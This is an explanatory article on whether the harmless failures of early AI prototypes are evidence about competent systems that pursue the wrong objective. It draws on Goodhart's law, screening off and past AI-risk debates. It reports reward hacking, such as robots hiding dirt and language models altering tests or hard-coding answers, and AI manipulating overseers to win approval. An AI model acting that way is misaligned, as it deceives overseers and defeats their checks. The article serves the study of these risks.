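# What the failures of early AI prototypes say about the failures of systems that nearly work

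## What are the two kinds of failure, and what is in dispute?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) expect their programs to fail at first. An early version may crash, learn nothing or settle for a poor solution, but the damage seldom goes beyond lost time. People who study the risks of more capable systems are concerned with a second kind of failure, in which a program's abilities work but it uses them for something its designers did not want. Researchers and commentators disagree about whether the long record of harmless failures is evidence about this second kind and, if so, whether it should reassure or worry anyone about to run such a program.

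### Two cleaning robots

Suppose a company trains a robot to clean offices using a score. At the end of each shift a camera photographs the floor, and the less dirt the picture shows, the higher the score. After weeks of training, one version of the robot still spins in place. The floor is as dirty as ever, and the engineers switch the robot off. Another version finds its way around the furniture, vacuums, mops and empties the bins. It also sweeps some of the dirt under a rug, out of the camera's view, because in training that raised the score faster than picking the dirt up.

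The spinning robot is an example of a prototype failure, in which the system never becomes able to do its task. A program that crashes on starting is another. The sweeping robot is a near-working system, which means that its general abilities work and it does most, but not all, of what its designers intended. Any failure of such a system is a near-working failure. The dirt under the rug is a wrong-objective failure, a near-working failure in which the system competently pursues something its designers did not want. Here, "pursues" means that the robot's behaviour reliably produces a clean picture by whatever route is available, and implies nothing about desires.

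These definitions classify failures by the system's ability, not by the harm they cause. A spinning robot can break a lamp, and a little dust under a rug hurts nobody. Whether prototype failures are mostly harmless is therefore an empirical question.

The sweeping robot resembles a well-known example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which used a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate accidents in machine learning. If its designers reward it for an office free of messes, it might disable its own vision or cover the messes with something it cannot see through. If they reward it for each mess it cleans up, it might make new messes to clean. The paper calls this "coherent but unanticipated behavior", whereas the spinning robot's behavior is not coherent.

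A near-working system can also fail when its objective is right. Even if the second robot's score were perfect, so that hiding dirt under a rug couldn't raise it, the robot might still push a wet mop into an electrical outlet once in ten thousand shifts. Amodei and colleagues distinguish such cases from faulty objectives, which lead to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. When the objective is right, harm can still come from too little data, badly chosen data or a model too simple for the job. For example, a robot that has learned to clean offices may behave dangerously on a factory floor. More and better training data would help with that problem, but it wouldn't stop a robot from hiding dirt under a rug and might make it better at doing so.

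So a system that "nearly works" is not necessarily pursuing a wrong goal, and some measurements support the distinction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked language models the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each, and split the models' error into bias, which recurs from one attempt to the next, and variance, which differs between attempts. Variance's share of the total error ranges from 0, where every error is consistent, to 1, where every error is inconsistent. On exam questions, programming tasks and safety questions, this share grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Within one family of models, the larger ones erred more consistently than the smaller ones on easy questions but less consistently on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

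That is evidence that capable models often fail by being erratic. It is weaker evidence about wrong objectives, because bias also includes other consistent errors. A model that gives the same false answer to a chemistry question thirty times may have learned something false. Both the robot with the rug and a robot that consistently mistook brown carpet for mud would show up as bias in such a test.

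### Training against a score

A learning program contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine what it does in each situation. Their starting values are more or less arbitrary, and so is the program's initial behaviour. The program acts, a scoring rule rates the result, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction expected to raise the score. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. For systems that act step by step, such as robots, the usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the score is called the reward. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treats the method as a framework for making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty and with delayed consequences. The cleaning robot, for example, receives its reward at the end of a shift, so training has to spread the credit over thousands of earlier movements.

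The designers' intention enters this cycle only through the scoring rule, which is usually a stand-in for what they want. The company wants a clean floor, but it scores the robot on how clean the floor looks in a picture. While the robot can do little more than push a vacuum cleaner, the picture and the floor improve together. Once it can lift a rug, it can improve the picture by hiding dirt underneath. Amodei and colleagues give the example of bleach. A cleaning robot that uses more bleach is ordinarily probably cleaning more, so bleach consumption looks like a fair measure of work. But if the robot is rewarded for consumption, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI researchers usually use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for scoring well on the stated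 measure without doing what it was meant to capture.

A stand-in does not always mislead, and in simple cases we can say exactly when it does. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives an example of a household robot and three rooms. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, while the robot's score is the number of clean rooms. The score ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, but the owner prefers the clean kitchen, which is worth 3 rather than 2.5. In this environment, the robot can game the score exactly when the score and the true reward rank some two sets of rooms in opposite orders. If the kitchen is worth only 2, no such pair exists, and the score is safe to optimize even though it still ignores differences in the rooms' worth. How wrong a scoring rule looks is therefore a poor guide to how badly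 a capable robot will behave under it.

Training in small steps also accounts for many prototype failures. Suppose the company subtracts points for collisions. A robot that spins on the spot loses no points because it hits nothing. If a small change in its parameters makes it roll forward a little, it bumps into a desk long before it cleans anything, its score drops, and the next adjustment sends it back to spinning. The robot has reached a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a much better one exists. To learn to clean, it would first have to drive clumsily and score worse than it does by spinning.

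Sweeping dirt under the rug may also be a local optimum, since a robot that began to pick up all the dirt would at first be slower and score lower. The two robots differ in how much each had learned to do by the time it got stuck.

### When one fact makes another irrelevant

Much of the disagreement depends on an idea from probability theory called screening off. The term comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, whose book *The Direction of Time* was published in 1956, after his death. Reichenbach argued that when events tend to occur together but neither causes the other, the correlation comes from a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) includes an example that goes back to Richard Jeffrey in 1969. When the mercury in a barometer falls, a storm often follows. The barometer doesn't affect the weather, but a drop in air pressure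 causes both events.

Someone who sees only the barometer has good reason to expect a storm. Someone who already knows that the pressure has dropped learns nothing further from the mercury. If the barometer is broken and the mercury stays where it was, a storm is exactly as probable as it would have been with a working instrument. In general, a fact W screens off evidence E from an outcome F when

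P(F | W, E) = P(F | W)

P(F | W) is the probability of F given that W is true, and P(F | W, E) is the probability of F given that both W and E are true. In the example, W is the drop in pressure, E is the falling mercury and F is the storm. Reichenbach's own condition was that E and F are independent given W, or P(E and F | W) = P(E | W) × P(F | W). If P(E | W) is not zero, dividing both sides by it gives the formula above.

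Common causes and chains of causes both produce screening off. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example of a chain in which night-time sets off a sprinkler and the sprinkler makes the pavement slippery. Once we know that the sprinkler is running, the time of day doesn't help us predict whether the pavement is slippery.

The idea has two limits. E is redundant only for someone who knows W, and W has to block every route between E and F. The forum's reference entry *screening off* warns that the equation may fail if some other path connects them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about common causes. If two events share two separate causes, knowing about one cause leaves the events correlated through the other.

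### The dispute

One side argues that because AI programs usually fail by not working, a faulty AI will probably be harmless. The LessWrong thread *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness* contains nearly this argument. It discusses classes that Geoff Anders of the organisation Leverage Research taught in 2011 on the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities like a person's. One commenter responded to the worry about a "seed AI", a program that could go on to improve itself, by predicting that it would almost certainly crash soon after its first start. The commenter also thought it very unlikely that anyone would build a dangerous version without first building many crippled ones.

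A later essay, *the bullseye framework*, applies the reasoning to systems that do work. By this argument, developers fix the bugs that hurt a system's performance at its intended job and leave the others, so an AGI would still have flaws, above all in activities it wasn't built for, such as conquering the planet. Even a nearly working system with a wrong objective would therefore be bad at the things that would make it catastrophic. One objection in the same discussion is that developers may well train an AGI in abilities that conquest would require, such as strategic planning, influencing people and controlling physical systems.

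The other side argues from the definition of the problem. A program that crashes can't take over anything, so a dangerous AI is by assumption one that works, and the record of crashes is irrelevant to it. Let W be the fact that a given system nearly works, E the fact that its predecessors crashed or learned nothing, and F the event that the system does serious harm. This side claims that W screens off E from F, meaning that once we know W, learning E doesn't change the probability of F.

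*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* takes a related but bolder position. Alignment is the work of making a system pursue what its designers intend. The essay argues that studies of present systems do not refute pessimistic theories about AGI, because the two have different subject matters. That sets aside the successes of weaker systems as well as their crashes, which is much more than the inference about crashes needs.

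To some extent the two sides are estimating different quantities. The probability that a given AI project ends in serious harm breaks down as

P(F) = P(W) × P(F | W) + P(not W) × P(F | not W)

If systems that never work do no serious harm, the second product is zero, leaving P(W) × P(F | W). A long record of crashes is a reason to think P(W) is low for any single attempt, but people who call the record irrelevant can accept that and still hold that P(F | W) is high. Developers also repair programs that crash and run them again. A project that continues long enough may produce a working system however often it failed before, and from then on only P(F | W) matters.

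Being close to the intended design does not settle how large P(F | W) is. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]*, a forum draft, argues that a nearly friendly AI can be more dangerous than one whose builders never attempted friendliness. Its example is a machine that loves mankind, concludes that mankind is like an old, sick dog, and releases a virus that keeps people intensely happy until they die. This thought experiment shows that a small departure from the design need not mean a small amount of harm, but it does not indicate how often near misses would turn out that way.

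A third possibility is that early failures warn of harm from the working system. In the 2011 thread, someone replied to the prediction of crashes that if the code is that full of bugs, it is absurdly unlikely that the "intelligence" part will work well enough to be friendly the first time it works at all. On this view, the crashes would make harm from the working system more probable, so that P(F | W, E) is greater than P(F | W). This requires a connection between E and F that remains given W, such as a shared cause. For example, engineers in a hurry might leave a fault in the robot's steering and also choose a single camera to judge whether a floor is clean. Repairing the steering would make the robot work, but it would still rely on the single camera.

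The inequality can also go the other way, because engineers who have watched twenty versions fail may have learned how to test the twenty-first. Amodei and colleagues observed in 2016 that developers of relatively simple systems could often correct a gamed reward in the ordinary course of development, with little loss. For example, if a system for placing advertisements has an obviously broken feedback loop, developers will find the fault in testing, or the system will lose some revenue until someone replaces it. They expected the problem to become more severe with more complicated rewards and with systems that act over longer periods. Some early failures are not evidence about later versions. If the first robot spun because of a loose wire, tightening the wire removes the cause, and the spinning has no bearing on what the next version will do with the rug.

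## Would a badly built AI simply not work?

Some sceptics predict that a seed AI would crash on its first run, because programmers see much of their software fail before it does anything useful. Others expect a faulty AI to run but accomplish little, and still others think that a machine confused about its goal would be too confused to become powerful. All of them doubt that a serious design error would leave a machine's abilities intact. Whether they are right depends largely on where in the program the error lies and who has a chance to notice it.

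### Which programs crash?

Geoff Anders's lessons in 2011 led up to the argument that if an AGI with almost any goal would cause a catastrophe, and humans will soon invent an AGI, then a catastrophe will come soon. A commenter in *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness* objected that the same form of reasoning would prove that computer programs crash, because almost any computer program crashes. A second commenter replied that it would also prove that books are gibberish, because almost any string of characters is gibberish. The argument about books needed a further premise, that a sensible book is very hard to write and a naive first attempt will almost certainly fail. The second commenter thought Anders could have used a similar premise for AGI but had left it out.

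In surveys before and after three sessions, Anders's students shifted towards expecting AGI to have a larger and worse impact. Critics in the thread complained that he had no control group and had set out to convince the students. Anders replied that he was testing a method of persuasion. The shift is therefore no evidence about what an AGI would do.

The example of the books shows why "almost any" is a poor guide. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10^1431 different strings of a thousand characters. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but libraries don't choose their books at random from those strings. One commenter argued that a program picked at random likewise tells us very little about real programs, because intelligent people select the real ones. Another replied that most programs do crash, but users rarely see it because programmers test and change each program until it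 stops crashing. This commenter added that debugging would be a lot harder with an AI that modifies itself.

One commenter was thinking of programs on sale, which mostly run, and the other of first drafts, which often don't. A seed AI starting for the first time is a first draft, so the sceptic is probably right that it would crash. The program that might do harm comes later, after its developers have fixed whatever stopped it. By then, selection by debugging, the removal of frequent and visible faults through testing, has left mostly rare or unseen ones.

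Suppose the cleaning robot begins with a hundred faults. Ninety make it stall or spin, and ten affect what it does with dirt that the camera can't see. Engineers who test it by looking at the camera's pictures may repair all ninety and none of the ten. The robot then has only ten faults, all concerning hidden dirt. Debugging made the robot capable enough for those faults to matter, though it did not create them.

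The same question about selection comes up in a better-known version of the "almost any" argument. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) attributed this version to the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with AI risk. According to this version, a superhuman AGI would have an architecture from "the vast majority of mind-architectures", which do not fit human values closely enough to keep humans around. Goertzel granted that the argument makes sense to anyone who accepts its premises, but he rejected them.

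Developers don't choose architectures at random, and their designs may well resemble human minds more than randomly chosen ones would. That is a reason to distrust estimates based on all possible minds, but only a weak reason to expect safety, because selection improves the properties that developers can measure. Even if a company selects strongly for the cleaning robot that produces the cleanest pictures, it may end up with one that hides dirt under the rug.

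### The first run and the first run that works

Someone in the students thread had argued that developers would not be able to debug a seed AI, because it would try to take over the world the first time they ran it. The sceptic replied by predicting a crash, which is a good answer for the first run. The reply about faulty code concerns a later run, the first on which the intelligence works, so both replies can be right.

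The sceptic expected many "mentally crippled" AIs before a dangerous one. How much protection these give depends on how they fail. If a program works about as well as a mouse's brain, its developers can watch what it pursues and correct it. A program that crashes at once shows them nothing about what it would pursue if it ran, so two hundred crashes give less protection than five feeble programs that run. But if repairing a single fault makes a program intelligent, there may be no feeble versions to watch.

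Sceptics in the thread expected to have such versions. One wrote that the first machine intelligences would be stupid, and that by the time people were developing smarter ones, other trustworthy smart machines would be available to keep the new ones in check. They also expected better test harnesses, which are programs that restrain another program while testing it. These plans are reasonable for faults that a tester can recognize. But the question at issue is whether a smart machine is trustworthy, and a second robot that inspects the floor through the same camera as the first will make the same mistake.

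A harness for an AGI also has to let out enough information for people to judge the AGI's goals, without letting the AGI do damage. Ordinary programs rarely pose this problem, because nobody worries that their output will persuade the tester of something.

One commenter found engineers' record of failure more interesting than fifty years of failed attempts at AI. That record includes deaths from cars, trains, ships, aeroplanes and rockets, as well as failed bridges and tunnels. The commenter said that most of the harm is either deliberate, as with nuclear bombs, or accepted by society, as with car accidents, and that only a small fraction comes from accidents nobody had counted as a calculated risk, such as the loss of the Titanic or the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

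The Titanic and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge are a better comparison than a record of crashes, because both worked before they failed. The Titanic was sailing at nearly full speed when it struck the iceberg, and the bridge carried traffic for about four months. The comparison supports some optimism about competent engineering. It is less useful for judging the risk of wrong objectives, because ships and bridges don't find new ways to raise a score, as an AI can.

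### A program that runs and does nothing

AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has served as a test case for the view that a badly designed AI would run without achieving anything. AIXI receives observations and rewards from an environment about which it initially knows nothing. It considers every computer program q that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A program that is one bit longer counts half as much. AIXI then follows the rule for acting, π, that gives the largest value of

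Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π)

R(q, π) is the total reward that π would collect up to some fixed time if q correctly described the environment. No computer can calculate this sum exactly. Practical approximations use a limited set of hypotheses and estimate future rewards by random sampling, which is why they are called Monte Carlo methods.

AIXI's formula contains rewards and nothing else that anyone might value, so some people regard AIXI as unfriendly by design. One of them offered to demonstrate this by running an approximation on a university server, with access to the entire machine, and publishing the logs. The same person predicted that not much would happen, because the reward would be vague and the program would have too little computing power, but the program would not develop a moral sense either.

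Others also expected little from the program. One suggested that it would probably drop a rock on itself long before it learned enough to be dangerous, though it might overwrite files that somebody cared about. People had already run approximations on small, tightly bounded problems, and none had taken over anything. A sceptic wanted an example of a program that was unfriendly in itself, rather than one that hardly ran.

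The proposed experiment could not have reassured the sceptic much. If the approximation did nothing on a small server, that would be because it could search only a few hypotheses and action sequences. It would still be choosing among them by reward alone. Its inactivity would be evidence of limited computing power, but not of what it would do with a million times more.

Nobody can build AIXI, the ideal agent, and people who build useful systems supply much more than a reward. They choose what the system can represent, which methods it uses and what it can affect. Anyone who argues that these systems are dangerous because AIXI would be has to show that those choices don't change the outcome.

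Even a program with very little intelligence can do harm. Connected to a car, a plane or an excavator, it can be dangerous in at least the ways that an untrained or drunk operator is. In the same exchange, someone objected that this is a failure to function, whereas people fear that advanced AI will pursue unfriendly goals very competently. The objector called the two dangers orthogonal. They are, in the sense that a system can pose either danger without the other, although a shared cause could still make them occur together.

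### Too confused to be powerful

Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, argues that the frightening scenarios describe machines so incoherent that we can dismiss them as extremely implausible. In one example, from a 2012 New Yorker article by Gary Marcus, an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore sees a conflict between the machine being intelligent enough to be unstoppable and its believing that benevolence might involve forcing people into something violently against their will. Most people would take such a proposal from a human as a sign of insanity, and he asks why it should be compatible with superintelligence in a machine.

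The argument is stronger if we consider how the machine became intelligent. A program so confused about the meaning of "pleasure" would presumably also be confused about electricity, money and weapons. It would make disastrous mistakes throughout its development, so it would never become powerful. On this view, a wrong objective results from general confusion, which would also make the AI fail while it was still a prototype.

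A dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard shows where this reasoning can go wrong. Yudkowsky imagined training a neural network to recognize smiling human faces, then giving a powerful AI the goal of producing whatever the network classifies as a smile. The AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky thought the example showed a general problem with supervised learning and reinforcement, the methods Hibbard had proposed. Hibbard (2006), in *Re*, an email to several mailing lists, denied that it demonstrated a general problem.

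Whether the AI is being stupid depends on how its parts fit together. If one part plans and another scores the results, the planner may be able to tell a molecular smiley face from a person even though the scorer gives both the same score. The robot with the rug works this way. It can tell a dirty floor from a clean one and has to keep track of the dirt to hide it, so better understanding would help it find more hiding places.

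In a second design, the same machinery both guides the AI's plans and defines its goal. An error in its concept of happiness would also spoil its predictions about people, so its plans would tend to fail. Loosemore's argument is strong when applied to this design. The main question is therefore whether developers will build systems whose goals draw on everything they understand, or systems that use their understanding to satisfy a separate score.

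Loosemore also considers a safeguard he calls checking code. Before the AI acts, this code compares its plan with what the programmers now say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI with a preference for satisfied programmers might best fulfil that preference by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to check before acting would rewire anyone before checking. In his view, Yudkowsky tacitly assumes that the AI ranks efficiency above every other instruction, and a designer could rank it lower.

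The two men are describing different designs. If the AI is built to maximize the programmers' satisfaction, rewiring their brains may well give the highest value. If every plan must have their permission, then rewiring needs permission too, and Loosemore is right. The second design still has to specify what counts as a plan. An AI that needs approval for surgery but not for its choice of words could describe the surgery in whatever way was most likely to win approval.

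### Two pictures of a mind

Loosemore traces the scenarios to the assumption that an AI would be what he calls a Canonical Logical AI. Such a system stores statements about the world, derives further statements from them, and chooses actions to maximize a number that represents how good each outcome is. He contrasts this with "swarm relaxation", in which a very large number of small elements, many without any clear meaning, adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. A swarm system would weigh a plan to drug everybody against thousands of pieces of knowledge about what people want, most of which would count against it. Loosemore knows of no logical AI that works at a human level, but he counts the roughly seven billion human beings as swarm systems that do.

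Loosemore adds that people who fear logical AI assume a "doctrine of logical infallibility", meaning that the machine treats its own conclusions as beyond question. He points out that developers routinely put sanity checks into their systems. He argues that a machine as intelligent as its creators would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it often has to cut a search short. He therefore expects an AGI with an incoherent design to notice the problem and modify itself, probably becoming safer.

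Seven billion people are good evidence that intelligence can exist without a single rigid goal, but they are less reassuring about how such an intelligence would behave. Weak constraints are by definition ones that other constraints can outweigh, and intelligent people have concluded that the state should sterilize others by force. Not every moral question has an agreed answer that developers could use to train the constraints, either.

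The argument from self-doubt also has a gap. A robot that doubts whether the dirt is still under the rug may look, but looking will not make it question whether it should be raising its score. It would question that only if its designers made it treat the score as fallible evidence of what they want. Otherwise, it has no standard by which a difference between its score and their wishes is a defect to repair.

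People who defend the worry say that the machine knows what we mean but doesn't care. Superintelligence would give it an accurate picture of our values, which it would use like any other fact. Similarly, we understand that natural selection favoured sex because it leads to children, but we use contraception anyway.

It is hard to fix this by programming the machine to do what we really mean, because programmers write the first version, and that version determines what later versions will try to become. If they tell it to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to understand them, they still have to specify which values those are in a form the early version can use. They cannot ask the finished superintelligence for help, because it does not yet exist.

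### Why would errors spare the abilities?

Alexander Kruel, who took part in these debates, asked why mistakes should damage an AI's goals while leaving its abilities untouched. If programmers make errors everywhere, some of those errors should affect the parts that do the planning. He also argued that each generation of software has been better than the last at understanding what people mean and doing it, with no obvious reason for the trend to stop. He saw no explanation of how this trend would produce a generation with superhuman understanding that was catastrophically worse than all its predecessors at doing what people mean.

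One answer is that errors do occur everywhere, but training corrects only some of them. If the cleaning robot misjudges the width of a doorway, it hits the frame and its score drops, so training corrects the misjudgement without anyone having to notice it. If the score rewards a clean picture instead of a clean floor, that error doesn't lower the score, and more training makes the robot better at producing clean pictures. Only a person who compares the score with what the company wants can find the error.

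An error in the score can easily leave a robot's abilities intact. Suppose a programmer accidentally types a minus sign in front of the score, so that training rewards dirt. The program that adjusts the robot's parameters still works as well as before, so the robot will learn to find its way around the furniture, and it will use this skill to spread dirt. A mistake in the adjusting program, by contrast, would probably produce a robot that spins.

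Defenders of the worry give further reasons to expect abilities to improve faster than goals. Far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe. Intelligence helps with almost any goal, while friendliness to humans helps with very few. Improvements in ability also build on one another, since an AI that is slightly better at programming can write a better programmer. Values may not improve in the same way, because an agent that is half good and edits its own morals could end up 40 percent good as easily as 60 percent.

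Kruel's history of software is still useful evidence, because customers and users give feedback about goals, at least when they can see the results. A navigation program that took drivers to the wrong town would not last long, however clever its route planning. The trend he describes gives us reason to expect software to keep getting better at serving people in ways they can see. But it doesn't cover behaviour that users cannot see, or a system that behaves well only while people can correct it. Yudkowsky's smile-seeking AI was meant to be an example of this. It seems to work during development, when producing human smiles is the best it can do, and fails once it can produce something else that the network scores just as highly.

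### What language models add

Language models, which the participants in these early debates did not have, give each side some support. Developers first train such a model to predict text and then adjust it towards answers that people or other models rate highly. Much of the model's knowledge of what people mean comes from the first stage. When asked, a current model will explain why someone who wishes for happiness would not want to spend their life on a dopamine drip.

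Language models gained a fair understanding of phrases like "be friendly" by learning to predict text, without anyone having solved the general problem of meaning. This counts against the expectation, common among people worried about AI, that making a machine understand such a phrase would be at least as hard as building friendliness into it directly. The understanding also came early enough that developers can now describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language and use one model to judge whether another follows it, which eases the problem of timing. Kruel's expectation that better software would understand people better has held up well.

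But models sometimes fail to follow instructions that they understand. When asked to repair a program so that it passes a set of tests, some models have instead altered the tests or written code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. Often the same model can explain that the programmer wanted a working program, and it remains useful enough for companies to sell. A failure to do what people mean is therefore not always a sign of general confusion.

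Language models are also a partial test of Loosemore's picture of a safer mind. They are networks of small elements without clear individual meanings, and they have no list of goals written as logical statements. They are flexible in much the way he predicted, but they still learn to exploit a faulty score when training rewards it, so a distributed design is not enough by itself. He could fairly answer that they are not the complete swarm systems he had in mind.

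A model can ignore an instruction without having the wrong objective. One that stops writing in French after a long conversation has probably just lost track of the instruction. Hägele and colleagues measured inconsistent errors, which is a reason not to assume a hidden aim behind each lapse. A wrong objective is more likely when the departures recur and tend to raise the score the model was trained on, as altering the tests does.

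### What experts made of "badly done AI"

Kruel also put the question to researchers. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates Kruel's interviews to 2011–2013, and AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 experts. He asked for the probability of human extinction "as a result of badly done AI", and defined "badly done" as an AGI that can modify itself and is not provably non-dangerous.

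This definition differs from the ordinary meaning of "badly done". A self-modifying AGI that behaves perfectly would count as badly done if nobody could prove it safe. A program that crashed on starting would not be an AGI, so the question would not cover it. Kruel was therefore asking mainly about systems that nearly work, although someone who read only the phrase "badly done" might have thought of shoddy software.

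AI Impacts reports that most respondents found extinction implausible. Its page gives a selection of shortened answers. Brandon Rohrer put the probability below 1 percent, Tim Finin at 0.001 and Peter Gacs near 1 percent. Pat Hayes answered zero and called the idea ludicrous. Pei Wang did not think it made much sense to speak of a probability. J. Storrs Hall could imagine extinction only through a military doomsday device. Michael Dyer considered the loss of human dominance certain and thought survival would depend on whether our "robot masters" decided to keep some of us.

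We can't tell from these answers how many of the experts thought a faulty AI would simply fail to work. Kevin Korb came closest to separating the question of whether a working AI would do harm from doubt about whether one will exist. He saw every prospect of building an AI that behaves reasonably towards humans, "should we be able to build one at all".

One interviewee thought that AIs meeting the definition already existed and had done little harm, so Kruel must also have meant a system at roughly human level. The phrase was awkward because an AI with no bad consequences would hardly seem to have been done badly enough. He then multiplied rough probabilities for five conditions: the AI has long-term goals of its own (0.1), lacks a social upbringing (0.1), finds spare computing power on the internet (0.9), has a goal that is very bad for humans (0.5) and has no equally capable peers (0.1).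 The product is 0.00045, which he raised to 0.001 to allow for other routes to extinction.

He gave faulty AIs an even chance of having a very bad goal, so his low total comes mostly from the other conditions. He also worried that his method favoured a small answer, because he had looked for factors that reduce the risk, and every extra factor below 1 makes the product smaller.

### When a near miss is worse than a wide one

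The sceptics all hope that errors large enough to matter will also stop the machine. *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* considers errors that leave it running. A friendly AI (FAI) is one that acts according to human values. The draft's author finds it hard to think of a flaw in friendliness that isn't horrific, "restricting to deficiencies that don't break AI". Besides the machine that kills people with bliss, the examples include an AI that cuts each person's brain apart to satisfy the slightly different desires of its two halves.

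The examples rest on the idea that an AI that cares about human beings will involve them in whatever it does, including its mistakes. If a discovery in physics upsets the concepts its designers built in, such an AI may revise its idea of a good life and impose the new idea on everyone. An AI that attaches no special importance to people has less reason to do anything to them in particular. In the draft, evolution is the one known example of a process that produced intelligence without aiming at friendliness. It produced humans, who protect some endangered animals and sign treaties on whaling.

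The author also expects many careless designs to disable themselves. If a chess program's legal moves included changing how it evaluates positions, the program would do that instead of playing chess. It would then have a perfect score and no further effect on the board. This is specification gaming, but the result is very like a prototype failure, and it gives the sceptics a better reason for optimism than ordinary crashes do.

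The comparison with evolution only weakly supports the claim that an AI far from its intended design would be safe. It is a single case, and humans have exterminated many species without hating them. An indifferent AI could also kill people for the materials or energy it wanted. One commenter on the draft objected that humans are not skilled or reliable enough to come close to a friendly AI, and are far more likely to build one that just kills everyone. On this view, a nearly friendly AI would be dangerous but is hard to build.

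A game of darts can show how skill and danger might be related. Let the bullseye, with a radius of 1, stand for AIs that work and are safe. Let the surrounding ring, out to a radius of 3, stand for those that work and are unsafe. Every throw beyond the ring is a program that doesn't work. If a thrower's horizontal and vertical errors each follow a normal distribution with spread σ, the probability of hitting the ring is

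e^(−1/(2σ²)) − e^(−9/(2σ²))

The results for three throwers are as follows.

| Spread of the throws (σ) | Doesn't work | Works, unsafe | Works, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 4% | under 1% |
| 2 | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| 0.5 | under 1% | 14% | 86% |

The worst thrower has a long and accurate record of harmless failures. Reducing the spread from 10 to 2 cuts those failures by two-thirds but makes an unsafe success about fourteen times as likely. Reducing it further makes the game much safer. The radii are invented, so the figures don't measure the actual danger of AI, but they show that risk can either rise or fall as crashes become less common.

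A real design has many more than two dimensions, and the draft's author thinks this makes matters worse. A circle fills about 79 percent of the square that just contains it, and a sphere fills about 52 percent of its cube. In ten dimensions, the figure is about 0.25 percent. If a friendly AI had to keep its combined error across all ten dimensions small, a developer who kept each error within its own limit would still usually miss the target. The geometry does not show whether friendliness has this shape, or whether designs just outside it would be terrible or merely disappointing.

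It also leaves open how to measure distance from the intended design. The robot that spins in place leaves the dirt where it was, but may differ from a good robot in thousands of parameters, while the robot that spreads dirt around the office differs by only a misplaced minus sign.

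## How have researchers told the two kinds of failure apart?

It is hard to measure how far a system is from its intended design, so researchers have instead sorted failures by the origin of the error, its consequences, what went wrong in operation, and whether the system's abilities or its goals failed. None of these divisions exactly matches the distinction between failures of prototypes and failures of systems that nearly work.

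### The origin of the error

Yudkowsky (2006) separates technical failure from philosophical failure in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008. A technical failure occurs when an AI doesn't work the way its builders think it does, because they have misunderstood their own code. A philosophical failure occurs when builders set out to build the wrong thing, so that even complete success would help nobody.

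One way to apply the division is to imagine that the system had done exactly what its builders intended. The failure is technical if the result would have been good, and philosophical if it would still have been bad. Suppose a company wants its cleaning robot to throw away everything staff leave on their desks overnight, believing they will be grateful. The plan is a philosophical failure even if the robot carries it out perfectly. If the robot also falls down the stairs, the company has both kinds of failure, which Yudkowsky's definitions allow.

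Yudkowsky calls the two categories informal and fuzzy, and one of his own examples shows why. Some programmers might build an AI to implement their favourite political system, expecting it to make people happy. The AI would be unable to reconsider that system, even after learning that it made people miserable, because the programmers had specified a means instead of the end they wanted. Yudkowsky classes this as a philosophical failure but blames it on a lack of technical knowledge, because a programmer who knew decision theory would have specified the end and left the AI to work out the means.

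Yudkowsky's main illustration of technical failure is a story about the US Army. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky warns that the story may be apocryphal, so it can explain the idea but isn't evidence for it.

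The network in the story was good at something, but a program that crashed on opening the first photograph would also have been a technical failure. Technical failures therefore include both the spinning robot and the robot with the rug, so we can't tell whether a system's abilities survived just from knowing that its failure was technical.

The philosopher Colin Allen made a different complaint in a comment printed with *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a later version of Yudkowsky's text. He thought the two warnings were hard to fault as rules of thumb but contained no practical advice, like a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high". He expected different routes to AI to bring different technical and philosophical failures, so a system built on explicit reasoning would fail differently from one built from the bottom up.

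The division is also hard to apply to a machine that nobody has built. Yudkowsky's example of technical failure was Hibbard's proposal for a machine that learns from human happiness. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, with one particular algorithm. We need to see the code to decide whether its builders have misunderstood it, and Hibbard had only outlined a design.

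### The consequences

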